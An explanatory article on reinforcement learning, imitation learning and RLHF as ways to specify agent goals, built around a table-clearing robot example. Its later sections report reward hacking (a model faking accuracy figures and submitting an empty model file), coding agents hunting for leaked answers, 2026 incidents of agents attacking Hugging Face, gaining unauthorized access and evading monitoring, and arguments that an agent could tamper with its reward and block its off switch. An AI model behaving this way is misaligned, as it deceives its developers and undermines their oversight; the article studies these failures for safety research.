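# Imitation learning, reinforcement learning and human feedback as ways to specify an agent's goals

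## What does it mean to give a learning agent a goal?

A learning agent is a computer system that acts in some setting and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote in advance. Game-playing programs, many robots and the language models behind chatbots are learning agents. The people who build them need a way to convey what they want, and machine learning offers three main ones. In reinforcement learning, a designer defines a score, called the reward, and training searches for behaviour that scores highly. In imitation learning, somebody performs the task and the agent learns to act as that person did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and a network trained to predict their judgements supplies the reward.

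### Agent, environment, policy

In the standard description, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, at each discrete step and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action from what it has observed. Most policies are probabilistic, and π(a | x) is the probability that policy π assigns to action a in situation x. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. Some setups also attach a number, called a reward, to each step.

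Often the environment has no reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at the AI company DeepMind, starts from this case and adds a user who has intentions and some way to communicate them to the agent. A policy solves what the paper calls the agent alignment problem if it produces behaviour in accordance with those intentions. The agent can't discover such a policy by studying the environment, however long it does so, because the intentions are in the user's head.

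This difficulty is easy to miss in games, because an Atari game has a score and a Go match has a winner, while answering email or running a business has neither. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with two kinds of surprising behavior. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that no human would have recommended, and it changed the course of the game. Other agents have exploited bugs in their simulators to gain points. Both are unexpected ways of scoring well, and telling the brilliant move from the cheating requires knowing what the user wanted.

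Leike and colleagues argue that a user's intentions can always be expressed as a reward in principle. Given the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants, we could reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in the set. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will behave as intended. Nobody can write this set down, so the argument doesn't help anyone train an actual robot, but it does show that the difficulty lies in getting the right reward from the user's head into the training process.

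### Three routes from a person to a policy

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 they all count equally. A reward that a program computes automatically from what happens, such as a game score, is an environment reward. A person has to write that program only once, and the agent can then practise millions of times without supervision, but writing it means turning a preference into a mathematical function. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this is fairly easy for some tasks, such as picking out the picture tiles that contain a traffic light, but that for many others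 precise mathematical language fails to capture the nuances.

Imitation learning does without the reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, takes recordings of somebody doing the task and trains the policy to predict what that person did next. Training makes this loss as small as it can:

L(π) = E[ −log π(a | x) ]

The average now runs over recorded pairs of a situation x and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1, the loss on that pair is 0. At a probability of 0.89 the loss is 0.12, and at 0.01 it is 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Cloning can also use other measures of error, such as squared error, but the log-probability version is the one that carries over to language models.

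The person has to perform the task, and perform it well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, note that this can be easier than writing a reward, and safer than letting a robot find things out by trial and error near people. The cost falls on the demonstrator. Leike and colleagues observe that demonstrations have to come from people who are expert at the task, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. A demonstrator must also have worked out already which actions lead to a good result, a puzzle known as credit assignment that reinforcement learning leaves to the agent. (Inverse reinforcement learning puts the same recordings to a different use: it infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, and a policy can then maximize that.)

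Learning from human judgements has two stages. People look at samples of behaviour and judge them, often by saying which of two is better. A network called the reward model, written r̂, learns to predict these judgements, giving higher numbers to behaviour that people prefer. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the learned score in place of a written one:

J(π) = E[ r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … ]

The person only has to recognize good performance. Leike and colleagues describe this approach as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it, and base it on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most humans learn what other people want, and because networks already learn categories, such as cat and dog, that nobody can define precisely. The second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome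 is easier than producing the right behaviour.

Whether the method can train agents to do things their users cannot do depends on that second assumption. Leike and colleagues support it with an analogy from computer science, where finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They also cite peer review as a case where assessing research is easier than doing it. They admit that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as hard as answering it, but argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the user also demands an explanation. Even when evaluation is easier, it can still be hard. Humans do poorly when asked to give numerical rewards directly, and tend to give scores that depend on what the agent has been doing lately.

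### A robot clears a table

To illustrate the differences, suppose a robot has a single choice to make about some dirt on a table. It can put the dirt in the bin (A), sweep it under the mat (B) or do nothing (C). Its owner wants the dirt in the bin, so the true value is 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

The reward designer can observe the table only through a camera above it. The reward is 1 if the table looks clean on camera and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for the robot's effort. The demonstrator is a person who usually does the job properly, sometimes skips it and very occasionally cheats.

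| Action | True value | Camera score | Effort cost | Reward after cost | Demonstrator's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bin the dirt | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| B: sweep it under the mat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

A reinforcement learner receives rewards only for the actions it tries. After the cost of each action is subtracted, it gets 0.7 for putting the dirt in the bin, 0.9 for hiding it under the mat and 0 for standing still. A cloning learner receives recordings, none of them labeled to show whether it went well. In a thousand recordings, about 890 show the dirt going into the bin, 10 show it going under the mat and 100 show nothing happening.

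For the third route, suppose a rater watches through the same camera and compares pairs of attempts. The rater prefers both A and B to C. Comparisons between A and B split about evenly, because both leave a table that looks clean. The reward model learns only from these comparisons. None of the three learners receives the column of true values.

### The goal someone wants, the goal on paper and the goal the agent pursues

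People use the word "goal" for three things that can differ. The first is what the owner intends, which is dirt in the bin. The second is the specification, which is whatever tells the agent what it is meant to do, such as the camera reward, the thousand recordings, the rater's comparisons or, in other systems, a written text. The third is whatever the agent ends up pursuing after training. Researchers at DeepMind have called these the ideal, design and revealed specifications, or, in the plainer words reported by Analytics India Magazine, the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour.

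A misspecification is a gap between the wishes and the blueprint. The camera reward has one, because it gives the same score to a clean table and a lumpy mat. Misspecifications often go unnoticed until circumstances change. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward with certain terrain in mind, and a robot that later meets terrain the designer never thought about. They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence, gathered in a particular setting, about what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

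Training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure as one where an agent does well in training, then competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video game in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level nearly always went together with getting the coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and kept doing so even when that no longer got it the coin.

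The word "competently" matters in that definition. An agent that acts incompetently in a new situation has lost its skill, and better training should help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why better training can backfire if the agent has the wrong goal. An agent might plan with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring component is biased, improving the predictions makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

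Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward that an agent's behaviour suggests it is optimizing. This gap can also have mundane causes. Rewards may be too rare to learn from, training may stall early, or the agent may never try the action that would have earned the most reward. A robot that does nothing all day might be pursuing idleness, or it might never have discovered that using the bin earns a reward.

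### The same three routes in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest treatment, the prompt is the situation x, the whole response y is one action, and the model is a policy π(y | x).

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, has the model predict the next token of existing text, over billions or trillions of tokens. It uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, and the demonstrators are the text's writers, most of whom did not know they were demonstrating anything. Supervised fine-tuning then applies this loss to chosen examples of prompts with good responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training methods by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning as closely related to behavioural cloning. It can need very few demonstrations. One project cited in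 the survey used only 1,000 varied, high-quality examples and got results comparable to those of much larger models.

RLHF usually starts from the fine-tuned model. People compare its responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write responses that score higher. For mathematics and programming, a program can often score responses by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. These scores are called verifiable rewards, and they are environment rewards in the sense above, since somebody has to write the check. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers turned to the correctness of the answer partly because judging each step of a model's reasoning during training is difficult or expensive. A correct answer is therefore a proxy for good reasoning, as the camera's view is for a clean table.

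The two kinds of training also differ in whose text the model learns from. Fine-tuning averages over responses that somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning averages over responses that the model has just written itself. Learning from one's own fresh behaviour is called on-policy learning. Mathematically the methods are closer than this makes them sound, and a single objective covers much of current practice:

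maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward r can come from a reward model or a checking program. The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues give stability as the main reason for including it.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two policies π and π₀ choosing among a few actions, it is

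KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

with the sum running over the actions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take the table-clearing demonstrator as the reference, with probabilities 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, and compare a robot that picks each action a third of the time. The three terms are −0.33 for A, 1.17 for B and 0.40 for C, which add up to 1.24. Nearly all of the distance comes from B, which the robot chooses often and the demonstrator almost never does. A robot that always bins the dirt lies only 0.12 from the demonstrator, because log(1/0.89) = 0.12. One that always sweeps it under the mat lies log(1/0.01) = 4.61 away.

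The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.72 instead of 1.24 when measured from the demonstrator to the robot that chooses evenly. It is infinite when measured from the demonstrator to the robot that always uses the bin, because the demonstrator sometimes takes actions to which that robot gives zero probability.

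## What goes wrong when the goal is a reward paid by the environment?

An environment reward depends only on what happens, so an agent can earn it in ways that nobody has thought of. Training on such a reward led AlphaGo to play move 37 of a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that no human would have recommended. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, and copying them more closely would have made such a move less likely. Its later training rewarded only winning, so it could favour strong moves that human players had overlooked.

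Verifiable rewards give language models the same freedom. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem accepts any method, including one unknown to the person who set the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build the reward for programming. They search public code repositories for a reported fault and the change that fixed it. They restore a copy of the repository to just before the fix and give it to the model with the fault report. The model earns the reward if its repair passes a set of hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. Nobody has to read the model's repair, so developers can run the process on many problems.

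Passing the hidden tests is still a proxy, or stand-in, for what the developers care about, which is a correct repair. Problems arise when an incorrect repair passes the tests or a correct one fails them.

### How training finds the cheat

The table-clearing robot gets a reward of 0.7 for putting the dirt in the bin (A), 0.9 for sweeping it under the mat (B) and 0 for doing nothing (C). A search for the highest reward first improves the robot's work by moving it from C to A, then makes it worse by moving it to B, where the search ends.

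Suppose the robot begins by choosing each action a third of the time. In every round, the training program multiplies each action's probability by e^(0.1 × reward) and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. Actions that earn more than the current average become more common, and the others become rarer.

| Round | Probability of A (also the average true value) | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward after cost |
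|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

For about 14 rounds the robot uses the bin more and more often, because it is mainly learning not to stand still. Once the average reward passes 0.7, using the bin earns less than average, and the probability of using it falls in every later round, while the reward keeps rising. An owner who compared the reward with the contents of the bin in the early rounds would see both rise, and might stop comparing them.

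Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point to the same pattern in published experiments, where the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses as the proxy keeps rising. Their examples include a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

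The owner can fix this particular reward with spot checks. If she lifts the mat on a random fraction p of occasions and gives no reward when she finds hidden dirt, B earns 0.9 − p on average. A still earns 0.7, so honest work earns more if she checks more than one time in five. She would need separate checks for dirt hidden elsewhere, such as behind the sofa.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy and J₂(π) its expected score on the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

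J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then improves the score but makes the result worse. If no two policies in the set fit this description, the pair is unhackable. The robot's reward is hackable because B has a higher reward but a lower true value than A.

Even without the effort cost, the camera score is hackable if the robot can choose at random. The score is then 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the robot must always do the same thing, this score is unhackable, because it ties A with B but never ranks a worse action above a better one. But a robot that uses the bin half the time and otherwise does nothing has a true value of 0.5 and a camera score of 0.5. A robot that always uses the mat has a true value of 0 and a camera score of 1, so the score ranks the worse behaviour higher.

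The paper's main theorem generalizes this to environments with finitely many states and actions. When all policies that choose actions according to the current state are considered, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless as a goal.

The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Policies with the same true value then lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with the same score. Unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel and true value and score increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises the score and lowers the true value.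 This holds even if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an informative, unhackable proxy that doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Such a proxy must be chosen carefully. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

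Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to narrow tasks, where a designer hopes to reward an agent for one job without having to write down everything else that people value. If those broad values are the true reward, the reward for the job is a proxy for them and, by the theorem, the pair is hackable.

How worrying this is depends on how strict a definition we want, and Skalse and colleagues concede that theirs is arguably too strict. It counts every disagreement between the two rankings, including ones that training would never come across. For example, a reward for washing dishes might penalize solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. Hackability also means only that some change of policy would be a hack, and training may never make that change.

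Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive. They want one that separates reasonable proxies from irrelevant ones and sets a threshold below which the outcome counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their alternative in terms of a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

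The robot's reward fails this less strict test too. With the demonstrator as the reference policy, the reward after cost and the true value have a correlation of 0.91, because the demonstrator almost never uses the mat. Yet the policy that maximizes the reward has a true value of 0, compared with the demonstrator's 0.89, so a proxy that tracks the true value closely on ordinary behaviour can still produce a bad policy when maximized.

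### Reward hacking by coding agents

Experiments have measured how often language models hack their rewards in artificial tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, but also shortcuts of the kind that ordinary test set-ups leave open. One job was to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, made up plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

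Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploits, but doesn't attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone. The two Claude models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so their 0% rates are evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and exploits.

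Cheating was more common on harder tasks. Thaman built harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, and no model's cheating rate fell. The rate for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, too small a rise to mean much alone. These results fit the arithmetic in the table, where cheating becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder.

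Thaman also tested stricter checks and less access to files that affected the scoring. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Thaman expects diminishing returns as models learn subtler exploits. Reading the models' reasoning is a weaker defence, because the models gave no rationale for 28% of the exploits.

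Models may keep looking for loopholes even after they have been closed. Gui took 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran coding models on each task three times. The test environment had no network connection and no trace of the later code that contained the fix. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Most began with an honest attempt and searched the project's history when they got stuck, and some then searched the rest of the machine. Models rarely looked for the answer on easy problems.

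Gui attributes this behaviour to training in environments that did leak the answers. This is plausible, since a search that can't succeed looks more like a habit than a calculation. But Gui studied only finished models, so the experiment can't show where the habit came from. Some of the behaviour Gui counts, such as listing installed software, can also be innocent.

Learning to cheat on tests might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Thaman cites two 2025 studies. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on many harmless examples of reward hacking. The models then hacked rewards in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then showed misaligned behaviour on prompts unrelated to code. Both groups taught the bad behaviour by example, so their results show that it can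 spread to other settings, but not how often ordinary reinforcement learning would produce it in the first place.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, many of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

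Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. According to METR, the agents also expected the scorer to check that they had reached the answer in the intended way, though METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. The impossible tasks complicate the case for stricter scoring. As with the robot, a check makes honest work more attractive when that work can succeed, but an agent can pass an impossible task only by exploiting the scorer.

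The incident took place in a test, so the agents were not earning a training reward at the time. We can only infer that reinforcement learning led them to care about scores, but the developers have made the same inference. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had its own incidents, both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

Both companies then paused some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements.

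*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents including three in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

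OpenAI stopped again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that agents could have used one of them to avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

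There is some evidence that training can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added security infrastructure as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted it in 56% of tests, and the newer Astra never did. OpenAI credits several changes, including more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. It designed this test itself, after an incident whose lessons it had already applied to Astra, so the result may not carry over to situations that look different.

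### Why a correct reward still leaves the goal open

Suppose the owner fixes the reward completely, so that the robot gets 1 if the dirt is in the bin and 0 otherwise. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, the training program adjusts the numbers inside the policy network, θ, after each action:

change in θ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | x)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction that most increases the probability of the action just taken. The reward r only scales the change. In most set-ups the policy never observes r, and it keeps working after training, when nobody computes r. So we can't tell from the formula what a trained policy is aiming at. Two policies that act alike throughout training get the same rewards, even if different goals would best describe them.

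If the dirt in the training room always lies at the window end of the table, a robot that learns to throw away whatever is there earns full reward. In another house, the same robot may throw away keys that the owner left at the window end of a table.

This is goal misgeneralization, and the coin-collecting agent of the previous section comes from the first experiments to demonstrate it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested the agent with the coin in random places. It missed the coin less often than a policy blind to coins would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behavior. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

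Other agents in the study learned other substitutes. One was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another was trained to reach a yellow line, but given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third learned to pursue keys as a goal, although it needed them only to open chests and was rewarded only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were worthless.

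Langosco and colleagues use a statistical criterion to judge whether an agent is literally pursuing a goal. They compare two explanations of its trajectories in the new environment, one in which it is optimizing some reward and one in which it is an arbitrary policy with no particular aim. If the agent earns little of the intended reward and its trajectories are more probable under the first explanation, they call it goal misgeneralization. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts rewards had learned different proxies, so it may be wrong to expect a trained network to have a single goal.

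*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that agents are likely to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or is rewarded more often. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though humans mostly care about things like food and love. The paper also gives a speculative example from language models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. This may have happened because the model learned a goal that generalized badly, even though the reward was adequate.

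More varied training helps, but random variety may include too few of the situations that matter. If the dirt lies away from the window in one training room out of a thousand, the window-end robot loses only 0.001 in average reward, and training may never correct so small a loss. We could instead measure regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns in a room and the most any policy could earn there. In the unusual room, the robot's regret is 1, the largest possible.

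*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximizing the average reward can produce goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing the worst regret can't. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than randomly varying the training environments, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The guarantee also holds only if training can produce the unusual room.

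### Could an agent take over its own reward?

So far, the robot has cheated without tampering with the camera. But the camera is an object in the room, and the program that turns its picture into a reward runs on a computer, so the robot might be able to alter either one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent seeking to maximize reward may therefore have an incentive to change the program or its output. The paper compares this with people taking drugs, and with experiments in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

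A fourth option for the robot, D, is to tape a photograph of a clean table over the lens. This takes 0.2 of effort once, and afterwards the camera score is 1 every day with no further work. Over one day, D earns 0.8, less than the 0.9 for using the mat. They tie at 1.8 after two days, and D is ahead from the third day on. After 30 days D has earned 29.8, against 27 for the mat and 21 for the bin. If the task never ends and the robot discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per day, D wins whenever γ is above 0.5.

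According to the argument for danger, a robot that has covered the lens stops receiving reward if anybody uncovers it. If the robot plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to keep its owner away from the camera and from its own off switch. A robot that can barely clear a table won't succeed at this, but a system more capable than its supervisors might. On this view, better cameras won't solve the problem, because the agent could take control of any physical channel that carries the reward.

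One weak point in the argument that an agent will take over its reward channel is the assumption that the agent wants the reward signal. During training, "put dirt in the bin", "make the table look clean" and "make the number go up" may all have earned the same reward, and the coin and key experiments suggest that agents often settle on a goal that is easier to learn than the reward. This makes a takeover less certain, but it doesn't make the agent safe, because its goal could be almost anything that correlated with reward during training.

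Training can also push an agent to pursue the reward signal itself. If the agent finds a way to tamper with the signal during training and this raises its reward, the update rule reinforces tampering as it would any other rewarded behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to understand a scorer at least behaved as though the score mattered more to them than the task.

An agent might, however, never try tampering, in which case the reward for tampering can't shape its behaviour. But humans can work out on paper how these exploits would increase reward, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't do the same. Another possible defence is to make the agent care only about the near future. With γ below 0.5, the robot leaves the lens alone, but it also gives up any job whose benefits take more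 than a few days to arrive, and it still sweeps the dirt under the mat.

Skalse and colleagues doubt that tampering is fundamentally different from other reward hacking. They note that if the state the reward function reads includes the effects of tampering, the function can penalize it. For example, a second camera aimed at the first would let the function penalize the taped photograph, but only until the robot tampered with the second camera too. They also observe that nobody has rigorously shown that a slightly wrong reward leads to catastrophe through power-seeking.

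### Learning what is bad by doing it

Learning from a reward also has dangers, because a reinforcement learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Suppose there is a vase on the table, and on one attempt in twenty the robot chooses at random among the three original actions and a fourth, a wild sweep that smashes the vase. In a thousand attempts it will make about 50 random choices, and about a dozen of them will break a vase. A reward of −100 for a broken vase doesn't prevent the first breakage. Removing the random choices isn't a simple fix either, because a robot that never experiments may never discover the bin.

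An agent that breaks a vase in a simulator does no harm, but one that learns by trial and error in the real world can cause damage. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) addresses a hard version of it, in which the agent isn't told how its environment works or which states are unsafe. Its method, ReQueST, starts with a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The system uses this model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, a person gives each step a reward, and a network learns to predict those rewards. An agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the network's predictions, and it then uses the same model to plan ahead and avoid unsafe states.

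The system tries to invent informative cases. It looks for cases where several copies of the reward network disagree most, and for cases unlike any it has shown before. It also looks for behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which teaches the network about disasters, and for behaviour with the highest, which is where reward hacking shows up. If the network has overrated the lumpy mat, the owner sees a simulated robot hiding dirt and can mark it down before a real robot does it.

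DeepMind tested ReQueST on a navigation task where the agent's starting point moved after training, putting it close to a trap it could previously ignore. The ReQueST agent never fell into the trap, while earlier methods failed to learn where it was. In a car-racing game, ReQueST also stayed on the road better than earlier methods. However, simulated users gave all the feedback, and both environments had fairly simple dynamics.

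The method shifts much of the difficulty to training the predictive model. DeepMind trained it on random behaviour or on safe demonstrations by experts. Random behaviour breaks vases, which the method was meant to avoid. Safe demonstrations avoid this, but a model trained only on them may be unable to predict what happens to a vase when it falls.

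## What does an agent learn from copying demonstrations?

An imitation learner can learn to avoid a vase without first breaking one. If the demonstrator always reaches around the vase, a robot that copies her well will too. But the recordings contain only what she saw and did, not her reasons or what she would have done in situations that never came up.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

To clone a behaviour, a developer splits recordings of it into pairs of a situation and the demonstrator's action. The training program feeds the situations to the policy network and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log-probability loss on the recorded actions. Training usually stops when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. After that, the weights stay fixed and the network chooses the robot's actions.

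For the table-clearing demonstrator, who chooses among the bin (A), the mat (B) and doing nothing (C), the average loss over many recordings is

L(π) = −0.89 log π(A) − 0.01 log π(B) − 0.10 log π(C)

The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the robot's probabilities exactly match the demonstrator's. A robot that picks each action a third of the time has a loss of 1.10, which is higher by 0.72, the KL divergence from the demonstrator to that robot. Every policy's loss is 0.38 plus the KL divergence from the demonstrator to that policy.

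Cloning therefore trains the robot to copy everything the demonstrator does, including her lapses, and even a perfect clone only matches her average true value of 0.89.

### How small mistakes add up

So far the robot has made a single choice. Suppose instead that clearing the table takes 100 arm movements, and that the clone gets 1% of them wrong when it starts from positions in the recordings. An image classifier with a 1% error rate would mislabel about one photograph in 100, because a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. But a wrong arm movement changes what the robot sees next. If the arm drifts somewhere the demonstrator's arm never went, the robot has no demonstration to copy and may drift further.

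Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps, and let e_t be the probability that the clone would choose differently from the expert at step t if the expert had made all the earlier choices. The error rate ε is the average of these probabilities, so they add up to εT. The clone first departs from the expert at step t with probability at most e_t. If each step costs at most 1, this departure adds at most T to the total, even if everything afterwards goes wrong. So

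extra cost ≤ T · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because a robot that gets every step wrong also has a total loss of 100. The actual loss depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake.

| Steps (T) | Error rate (ε) | Average bad steps if it recovers at once (εT) | Average bad steps if it never recovers | Bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
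| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the length of a task doubles the number of bad steps for a robot that recovers from its mistakes, but nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't. Ross and colleagues point to tasks where the number of bad steps grows with the square of the task's length, so no bound that grows more slowly can hold for every task.

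More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and included little about getting back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in.

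Their solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then performs the task while the program records the situations it gets into, and the expert labels each of these with the action she would have taken. The program adds the new pairs to the old ones, trains a new clone on all of them, and repeats the process. (Language-model developers use a similar idea in on-policy distillation, where a teacher model corrects text that the student has just written.)

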